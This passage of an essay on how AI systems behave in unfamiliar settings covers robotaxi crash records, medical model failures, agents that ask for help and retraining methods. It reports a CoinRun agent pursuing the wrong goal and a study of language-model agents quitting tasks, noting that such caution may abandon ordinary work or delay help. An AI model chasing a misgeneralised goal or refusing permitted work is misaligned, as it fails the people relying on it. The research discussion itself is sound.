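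The rest of the fleet had the same fault. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because it could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should stay still. Cruise said this could happen, for example, when a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

The investigation was not fully independent. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman (2024), who researches the safety of driverless cars, had to base his analysis on a redacted version of Exponent's report. But the sequence of events reflects badly on Cruise, and the company's own recall confirms the central fault. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the state believed Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning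 after the crash.

The Cruise crash is evidence about fallbacks, not about how often new surroundings cause crashes, because the car had not just moved to a new city. The crash and the power cut show why engineers cannot choose one fallback for every situation. A rule to stay put after any contact would have spared the woman further injury, but it would also leave a car with a scraped door standing in a motorway lane. Stopping is nearly always safe for a 50-kilogram robot on a wide pavement, but much less safe when the robot is halfway across a road.

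### Agents that ask too late

Sometimes a system carries on because it doesn't recognise that it needs help. The CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of the coin, is a useful test because its training leaves open which goal is correct, so asking would be sensible.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave the agent a mentor, a second program that had trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move. The researchers tried five ways of using the agent's uncertainty about its next move to trigger a request, such as asking when the probability of its most likely move fell below a threshold. All five improved the agent's results, but it asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin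 in an unusual place. An agent that asked at random moments did much better with the same amount of help, probably because some of its requests came early enough to be useful.

An out-of-distribution detector called Deep SVDD did about as well as asking for help at random. To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the altered levels to decide when the agent should ask. The program that received the raw picture asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps) than when it was absent (13.4%), and had apparently learned to ask near ledges. The researchers suggest that the agent's network never learned to represent the coin because it could earn its reward without doing so. If that is right, a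 detector that uses only the network's internal features cannot react to a misplaced coin.

Plaut's research agenda describes a 2026 repeat of the experiment by Czempin and colleagues, in which the mentor kept control until the end of the level after the first request. Two simple methods did best, though with only moderate success. In one, the agent asked for help when its confidence in its preferred move fell below a threshold. In the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step. More elaborate detectors, including Deep SVDD and a group of networks whose disagreement was taken as a sign of uncertainty, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

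A confidence threshold did badly in 2024 and well in 2026, most likely because the rules changed. If the mentor takes over for good, a single request at the wall is enough, because the mentor can go back for the coin.

Asking with a fixed probability at every step works for a similar reason. If the probability is 1%, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 39% chance of asking, while one that runs for 300 steps has a 95% chance. Most of the help therefore goes to levels in which the agent is stuck. Plaut stresses that this works only because reaching the wrong goal in CoinRun does no harm. A self-driving car that has turned into oncoming traffic could crash long before it asks for help.

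### A guarantee when somebody always answers

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out conditions under which asking for help is provably enough. An agent meets T situations, x₁, x₂ and so on. In each one it either acts on its own or asks a mentor and does what the mentor would do. Let μ(x, y) be the probability that action y in situation x avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and let m(x) be the mentor's action. The chance of getting through all T situations is the product of the separate probabilities. The agent's regret R is the mentor's chance minus its own:

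R = ∏ₜ μ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μ(xₜ, yₜ),

where ∏ₜ stands for the product over all T situations. If the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99999 each time and the agent with probability 0.999, then over 1,000 situations the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through and the agent has 37%. The regret is 0.62, although the agent looks almost as safe as the mentor in any single situation.

The agent also needs some way to carry over what the mentor has taught it. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

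|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

If the agent does in situation x what the mentor would do in a similar situation x′, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

Being able to ask for help does not by itself make an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks a mentor for help in an ever smaller share of situations can, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent cannot use an answer from one section to find the right action in another. It has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from these guesses add up.

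They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Their algorithm mostly follows such a method. It asks at random now and then, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. With Q for the number of requests, the expected values satisfy

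E[R] ≤ C · (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

E[Q] ≤ C · T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ).

Here C is a constant, d measures the complexity of the class of policies, n is the number of features that describe a situation, and D is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. The number σ is smaller when the situations are allowed to cluster more tightly, and for an even simpler class of policies it does not appear. As T grows, the regret goes to zero. If D stays bounded, the share of situations in which the agent has to ask for help also goes to zero, so the agent ends up almost as safe as the mentor and almost self-sufficient.

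An agent's requests for help may become rarer only very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper limit on the share of situations in which it asks for help shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of situations and n is the number of features that describe each one. After a million situations, this factor is 0.1 with one feature but 0.72 with ten. A real agent may need less help than the limit allows, but a camera image has far more than ten features.

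The theorem also requires the agent to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. A construction site without traffic cones resembles one with cones in almost every feature, yet a car that responds wrongly will hit the barrier, so L would have to be very large. The mentor in the model answers immediately, however many agents are asking, but in San Francisco the answers came late. Answers can also be wrong, as when a remote worker misjudged a school bus, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor.

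### Learning with nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. In each situation the agent either commits to the policy it brought from training or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, and it is worthwhile in the most familiar situation. Between any two situations, the reward from committing differs by at most a constant L times the distance between them, so it cannot drop suddenly. An agent that abstains does not find out what committing would have earned.

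An agent that commits at the outset, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very far from training, no agent can do well by learning, because it has no safe way to find out which situations it can handle. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore sets a boundary around familiar situations and always abstains outside it. Inside the boundary, it divides the situations into small groups and commits in each group until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average shortfall from the best possible choices goes to zero over time.

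The algorithm still makes mistakes inside the boundary, because it learns from them. The boundary keeps each mistake small relative to the total number of situations. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model no error is catastrophic if the run is long enough, but a fatal crash is still irreparable after the fleet drives another billion kilometres.

The assumption that abstaining always earns zero also fails in street driving. A car that abstains by stopping at a dark junction may block an ambulance. If the harm from abstaining depended on the situation, the agent would have to learn the risks of both acting and abstaining, and it could no longer treat doing nothing as the safe choice while it learned.

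### Language-model agents that may quit

Stopping is often easier for software that works through online tools. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models as agents in 144 simulated tasks, such as making payments and handling medical records. The instructions were well meant but left out something important. In one example, a user wants to withdraw all his Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

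Each model did the tasks with three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second said only that the model could quit. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless it could first get that information safely. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Mentioning the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The strict instruction raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

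The averages hide large differences. In the table, the number before each arrow is the score with no mention of quitting, and the number after it is the score with the strict instruction.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit under the strict instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19 |
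| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0 |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three quarters of the tasks and was rated about as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly gave up on tasks they would have got wrong anyway, which is plausible because the helpfulness scores were already low. GPT-5 was safer with no mention of quitting than most of the other models were with the strict instruction, so a model can also avoid harm without quitting. The small Llama model never quit, and the instruction did not make it safer.

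This is encouraging for the fourth premise, since a paragraph of text is a very easy safeguard to add. But Plaut, who supervised the study, points out that it cannot separate the effect of quitting from the effect of reminding the model about safety. The researchers also chose tasks in which something was missing, so the results do not show how often a cautious agent would abandon ordinary work it could have done safely.

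The scoring also favours quitting. A run gets the full safety score of 3 if none of the agent's actions was risky, so an agent that quits before doing anything gets full marks. That is fair for the Bitcoin withdrawal, where no money moves until the user replies. But the tasks also include software for controlling traffic and dispatching emergency services, where people may be harmed while the agent waits for an answer.

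## What happened when deployed systems were moved to new cities and hospitals

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators, recorded drives and video games, where a failure hurts nobody. But driverless taxis have been spreading from one American city to others since 2022, and hospitals have bought software trained on data from other hospitals' patients. Records from both kinds of move show where people were harmed and where they were not.

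### How a robotaxi company enters a city

When Waymo came to Minneapolis in November 2025, people drove its cars at first. According to Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025), these drivers use the cars' sensors to map the city and collect other data about its roads. The software then drives with a trained specialist in the driver's seat, first downtown and later in other districts. Waymo plans to remove the specialist once it has validated the technology on Minneapolis streets.

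During the supervised stage, Waymo compares the software's driving with a baseline and looks for local peculiarities. If any matter, it adjusts the software, tests the result on the road and in simulation, and includes it in a regular release, according to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). Employees are the first to ride without a specialist. In August, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that dozens of cars in Denver had been carrying staff for more than a month. In September, Waymo opened rides to people on a waiting list in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Opening the service to everyone takes longer. In Houston, Waymo carried more than 100,000 riders from its waiting list between February and August 2026 before it opened bookings to the public.

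The system that launches in a new city has therefore already been adjusted, and its safety record reflects the whole procedure. A good record shows that a careful company can move its cars safely, but it is much weaker evidence that a small change of surroundings is harmless in itself. Waymo does report that the local differences needing attention "are becoming fewer with every city", as the optimists would predict. However, the company doesn't say how many mistakes its specialists caught along the way, which would be the best evidence of how the software performs in a city before anyone has adjusted it.

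When Waymo launched in Denver, it also introduced a new vehicle and a new generation of its driving system. If the crash rate there turns out to be unusual, it will be hard to tell whether the city, the vehicle or the driving system is the reason.

### Injury crashes in five cities

The most reassuring evidence is Waymo's crash record. The company publishes its mileage without a human driver and counts every injury crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five cities. The table gives crashes with any reported injury per million miles.

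| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82 |

Crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody were 95% less frequent than with human drivers. The published rates imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

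The human crash rates come from police records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles by a team led by Waymo employees. In calculating the human rates, the study gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo's cars drive most, because human crash rates are higher in dense districts. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police.

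If police records are more complete than the researchers assume, the second adjustment somewhat overstates the cars' advantage. Without it, the human rate for all five cities would be 0.68 × 3.77 = 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74% overall and from 65% to about 49% in Los Angeles. The cars would still have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in all five cities.

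Waymo's own rates are more relevant to the effect of moving than the percentages, which depend heavily on how badly people drive in each place. The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates all lie between 0.52 and 0.86. The lowest is in Austin, which the company entered after the three larger cities. Waymo's rate in Los Angeles is about 50% higher than in Phoenix, and with more than 50 crashes in each city, the gap is unlikely to be chance alone. However, human drivers also have about 28% more injury crashes in Los Angeles. These figures show no increase like that of the Boston-trained planner, whose rate of planned collisions in Singapore was many times its usual rate.

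Crash rates do leave out dangerous driving that happens to hit nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### Checks by outsiders

Waymo collects these data, pays the researchers and chooses what to publish, so it matters whether others reach the same result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, did its own count of crashes for 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report their cars' crashes to the federal road safety regulator, including many trivial ones that no human driver would report. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They decided that about 22% would have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those crashes over some 50 million miles.

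Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. For injury crashes, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. IIHS made its judgments independently, but the mileage and crash descriptions came from Waymo.

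The results for all police-reportable crashes varied more by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, but it was 4% higher in Austin. The San Francisco figure may understate the reduction, because Teoh and colleagues compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's method gives more weight to the crowded streets where its cars mostly drive.

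The Austin figure means very little because it rests on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers in the study had about four crashes per million miles, which would mean roughly two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change the result substantially. Those early miles showed no benefit in Austin, but the record after 21 million miles is one of Waymo's best.

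One objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so their crashes have fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 167 crashes above a severity threshold, involving driverless cars from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. But the share was 14% for empty cars and 44% for occupied ones. Comparing only occupied driverless cars with human drivers shrinks the gap from 37.5 to 21.8 percentage points, so empty cars explain about 42% of it.

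This affects how severe the crashes look more than how many there were. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anybody is on board, and that its cars have had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle. That is a good reply, but the injury figures are still biased.

Insurance claims are another measure of safety, and they depend less on police records. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims over 25.3 million miles, 88% below the rate for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% below.

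### How many miles a claim about deaths would need

Waymo does not claim that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because they haven't driven far enough to show it. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American traffic death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, human drivers would cause about 3.0 to 3.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, there would be a 2% to 5% chance of no deaths over that distance. So even a record of no deaths would be just enough to suggest that the cars are safer.

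In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo car didn't cause the crash, but the method counts every crash regardless of fault, for human drivers too, so this death is part of Waymo's record. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have one death or none over this distance 11% to 20% of the time, so the low count could be due to chance. This estimate is rough because it uses a national average that includes rural roads and freeways.

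In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week in the spring of 2026, and at that pace they would need about 40 years to drive 8.8 billion.

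In a new city, even ordinary injury crashes are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as usual during their first 100,000 miles in a city, they would have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles. That is an average of 0.67 over the first 100,000 miles, and about half the time there would be none. Waymo publishes comparisons only for cities with enough miles, currently five out of 14. Atlanta first appeared in its figures after 5.4 million miles. By the time a city qualifies, the company has had months to find and fix any early problems.

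Insurers have to put a price on this ignorance. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a standard formula for estimating the crash rate of a city:

estimate = Z · (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) · (the average over all cities).

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1, and grows with the amount of driving in the city and with how much cities differ from one another. For the four cities in the study, which had 116 million miles in total, Z was between 0.12 and 0.46, so the average counted for more than the city's own record in all four. In a city the cars have just entered, Z is zero and the estimate comes entirely from other cities. Jang proposes giving more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, but calculates that testing whether this predicts crashes better would take about twelve cities. Each software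 release also changes the risk, so the older miles were driven by a somewhat different system.

Sometimes the older cities have nothing to offer. None of the five in Waymo's figures gets much snow, and Denver does.

### Too cautious for Miami Beach

Pavement delivery robots have also moved to new cities. Serve Robotics started in Los Angeles, where cars take corners fast and junctions are dangerous for a small machine, so it tuned its robots to choose cautious routes. *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that this caution did not suit Miami Beach, where drivers tend to cruise. Even in Los Angeles, one robot froze in front of a pet goat.

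These failures only made the service worse. A robot that takes a needless detour delivers a cold lunch, and one that stops for a goat on the pavement blocks the way for a few minutes. The story comes from a talk by a co-founder of the company and includes no figures, so it can't show that such robots are safe in general. The company also moved from the harder city to the easier one. A robot tuned for the slow traffic of Miami Beach would have been much more dangerous to itself and others at a junction in Los Angeles.

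### A pedestrian the software never recognised

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board (2019), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had classified her.

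| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | None, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, but partly in the car's lane |
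| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The car's sensors detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), which left ample room to stop. But the software could not classify her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Every time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as an object that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

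When the software finally predicted a collision, it did nothing for a second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. They had also programmed the car to only sound a warning and slow down gently if full braking could no longer prevent a crash. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it predicted the collision, a simple calculation that ignores the short time brakes take to build up force puts the impact at about 16 mph, with a sixth of the energy. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking fitted by the carmaker, Volvo.

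The last protection was a person in the driver's seat, who had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

The car was on its second lap of an established test route, so new surroundings did not cause the failure. The event was not rare either, since people cross roads away from crossings every day. On the machine's side, the cause was a series of design choices. The case matters to the argument about reassurance because the classifications kept switching for several seconds, which was a fairly clear sign that the software had not reliably identified what it was detecting, and it had no rule for driving more cautiously in response.

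### Two cars and one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, angled across a turning lane and a traffic lane, when a Waymo car struck the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, and nobody was hurt. Waymo explained in its February 2024 recall notice that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup wasn't facing the way the tow truck was travelling.

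The cause here was a rare event. Waymo has offered driverless rides in Phoenix longer than in any other city, and its cars had surely passed many towed vehicles there, but none towed in that way. The cars also detected the pickup, so an alarm triggered only by objects the system can't detect or identify would probably not have gone off.

Both cars ran the same software and met the same pickup, so a second crash within minutes of the first was almost to be expected, though it would otherwise have been very unlikely. The damage was slight because the speeds were low and the cars hit a truck.

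Neither the Tempe crash nor the two in Phoenix followed a move to a new city, so they are not evidence that moving is dangerous. They are indirectly relevant because a faulty rule does no harm until a situation triggers it, and that situation may be far more common in a different city. Uber's software, for example, would presumably have failed sooner in a city where everybody crosses in the middle of the block.

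### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

A medical model's failures are harder to notice than a car crash, which leaves a damaged car and usually a report. When the model fails, one patient in a ward of sick people gets treatment a little late, and nothing shows that software contributed to the delay. Researchers find such errors only by going through the records.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues tested how well neural networks detect pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals they weren't trained on. They used about 158,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai images and a third on both, then tested each on new images from all three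 sources. The table gives AUROC scores, which measure the chance that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it.

| Training images | Same source | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | – | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | – | 0.815 |

In all five comparisons, the networks scored lower at other hospitals than where they were trained, and in three the drop was too large to be explained by chance. The network with by far the best score where it was trained also had the largest drop.

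The network owed part of that excellent score to using the hospital where an X-ray was taken as a clue to pneumonia, which was no help in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34% of the images showed pneumonia, but at NIH only about 1% did. Zech and colleagues showed that a network can identify which hospital took an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, from details that have nothing to do with the lungs. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.861 on the combined collection. The numbers of images roughly confirm this, since about 91% of the images with pneumonia and about 20% of those without came from Mount Sinai, which gives ½ × (1 + 0.91 − 0.20) ≈ 0.86.

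A doctor would consider this a slight change, since a chest X-ray looks much the same in Indiana as in New York. More varied training data, which helped the tidying robots so much, introduced the shortcut here because one hospital had so many more sick patients than the other. The third network was still the best of the three in Indiana, but relying on its 0.931 score there could do harm.

### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

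Those networks were experiments, but Epic's sepsis model was already running in hundreds of hospitals when Wong and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the scale used above.

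Wong and colleagues compared the model's warnings with who actually developed sepsis in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The score was 0.63. At the alarm threshold the researchers used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised the alarm for 18% of all patients, and only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

The patients the model missed were not necessarily harmed, because doctors and nurses were also watching them. Staff had already begun treating most of the patients the model flagged. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not given antibiotics in time, 7% of all patients with sepsis. An alarm that adds so little is harmful mainly if staff come to rely on it, or if hundreds of false alarms lead them to ignore it.

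Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model to their own patients before using it, and that the study did not account for this. The objection is fair, and Waymo takes a similar step when it enters a new city. But a robotaxi company cannot easily skip that step, because a badly adapted car would soon crash, while a hospital can use a badly adapted model for years without noticing the problem.

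Performance also varies between similar hospitals. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the Epic model at nine hospitals in a single network and found scores from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.73. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, suggest one reason a score from one hospital may not hold at another. In Michigan, the model scored 0.87 when they counted its predictions throughout the hospital stay, but only 0.53 when they counted just those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a common early test for infection. The model seems to have been largely picking up signs that staff already suspected sepsis, and those signs depend on how each hospital works.

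### Breast screening at many sites

Newer results from breast screening are much more favourable. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites in Germany, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI software. The software marks normal images and warns radiologists if they seem to be overlooking a tumour. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they did not call back more women for further tests. Their freedom to choose when to use it may have skewed the comparison, and some of the researchers worked for the software's maker.

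A Swedish trial called MASAI avoided the first problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet* in 2026. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that the screening had missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be chance, but a serious hidden failure should have made the rate well higher in the AI group.

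These studies count the silent errors that most evaluations miss, so they are good evidence that medical AI can work at many sites at once. But the conditions were favourable, because screening programmes take standard images in a standard way, each study covered one country, and a radiologist read every image.

### Which failures come to light

Crash rates are a better measure of safety than a count of headlines, because they include the millions of uneventful miles that nobody reports. Teoh and colleagues point out that the Tempe crash and the one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian damaged public confidence and helped to shut down both companies' programmes, even though they may not represent how such vehicles usually crash. At Waymo's average rate and 4 million miles a week, its cars have between two and three injury crashes in an ordinary week, and most of them never become news.

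The reassuring crash rates for self-driving cars have a selection problem, because they come from a company that survived and was willing to publish its mileage. American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues read, 35% of Cruise's were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% to 19% for the other companies. Nobody can calculate crash rates from these percentages without mileage, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a new company's cars would be as safe as Waymo's.

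The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify these descriptions and compared the results with the coded fields on the same federal forms. An airbag had gone off in 112 crashes, and the descriptions of 20 of them did not mention it. The coded fields showed the driverless vehicle striking the other party in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only seven of these from the descriptions alone. Researchers who rely on the descriptions will underestimate how severe the crashes were and how often the driverless cars were responsible.

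These crashes had to be reported, but hospitals have no comparable duty to report the patients that a model like Epic's misses. The 1,709 missed cases in Michigan became known because researchers compared ten months of warnings with the patients' records. Without such a comparison, a hospital has no count of the cases its model missed.

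## Can failures be trained away with new data?

Engineers cannot repair a failure that nobody has recorded, so they could not use the cases that Epic's sepsis model missed in Michigan to improve it until researchers had counted them. The fifth premise of the argument for reassurance, that engineers can repair failures before the harm mounts up, is more plausible for driverless cars, because the cars record almost everything they do.

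The argument for retraining is that a whole fleet of robots can learn from one robot's failure, whereas when a new driver skids on wet leaves, only that driver learns from it. If a delivery robot catches a wheel in a tram rail, its makers can add the recording to the training data, retrain the policy and send the new version to every robot they have. A larger fleet also finds its failures sooner. If a new city differs in a limited number of ways from the one where the robots were trained, they will run into most of those differences within months, and retraining will make them work about as well in the new city as in the old one.

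### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

New data help only if they cover the situations in which the system goes wrong, and recordings of people rarely do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a training loop called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to deal with this:

1. An expert does the task, and the engineers record each situation together with the expert's action.
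2. They train a policy on these records.
3. They let the policy act and record the situations it gets into.
4. The expert labels each of those situations with the action he or she would have taken.
5. The engineers add the new records to all the old ones, retrain on the whole collection and return to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, they keep the policy that did best in validation.

The benefit appears in the bound on the total cost of mistakes. Let J(π) be the learned policy's expected cost over T steps and J(π\*) the expert's, and let ε be the policy's average chance of a mistake in the situations that *it* reaches. Then

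J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 5, the policy costs at most 0.5 more than the expert. For ordinary copying, where ε describes only the expert's own path and mistakes can compound, the bound was 10.

For the better bound to hold, the expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. A single policy of the chosen type must also be able to match the expert in all the collected situations, and the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which is true for the simple linear controllers in the experiments but generally not for deep networks.

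Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. A controller that learned only from a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all much alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, a program that copied an expert kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and the data did not show what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's program learned to free itself, but only after it had been stuck often enough.

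A learner therefore has to reach a bad situation before the expert can label it. This did no harm in the racing game, which put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. On a real street, somebody has to prevent harm while the learner makes its mistakes. A specialist in the driver's seat can do that, and letting the expert take over some of the time may even improve the data. Doing so slightly improved the results in the Mario game, where the expert moved the character past places where it would otherwise have stayed stuck.

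### Practising in a copy of the city

Companies usually adapt a driving model to a new city by fine-tuning it, which means training the existing network further on local recordings. People have to drive around the city to collect these recordings, which Wang and colleagues describe as slow and expensive. Their method, NOMAD, lets the model make its mistakes in a simulator and needs no recordings of human driving from the new city.

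NOMAD starts with a policy that has learned from human drivers in one city, such as Boston. It builds a simulator of another, such as Singapore, from a map of the lanes, the speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density, and gives each simulated car a starting point and a destination. Every car runs a copy of the policy, which learns by driving among the other copies. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. It also loses more points the further the policy's choices move from those of the original Boston policy. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy from scratch, without this link to human driving, it nearly always reached its destination but drove less like a person.

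The training took 72 hours on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent spread over several. The table shows failures before and after training, as a percentage of nine-second test scenarios. A car that both left the road and collided counts in both rows.

| Failure | Boston policy in Singapore | Singapore policy in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 57.7 → 7.7 | 63.3 → 13.6 |
| Left the road | 36.0 → 0.9 | 26.9 → 2.4 |
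| Collided | 3.9 → 0.7 | 11.2 → 2.6 |
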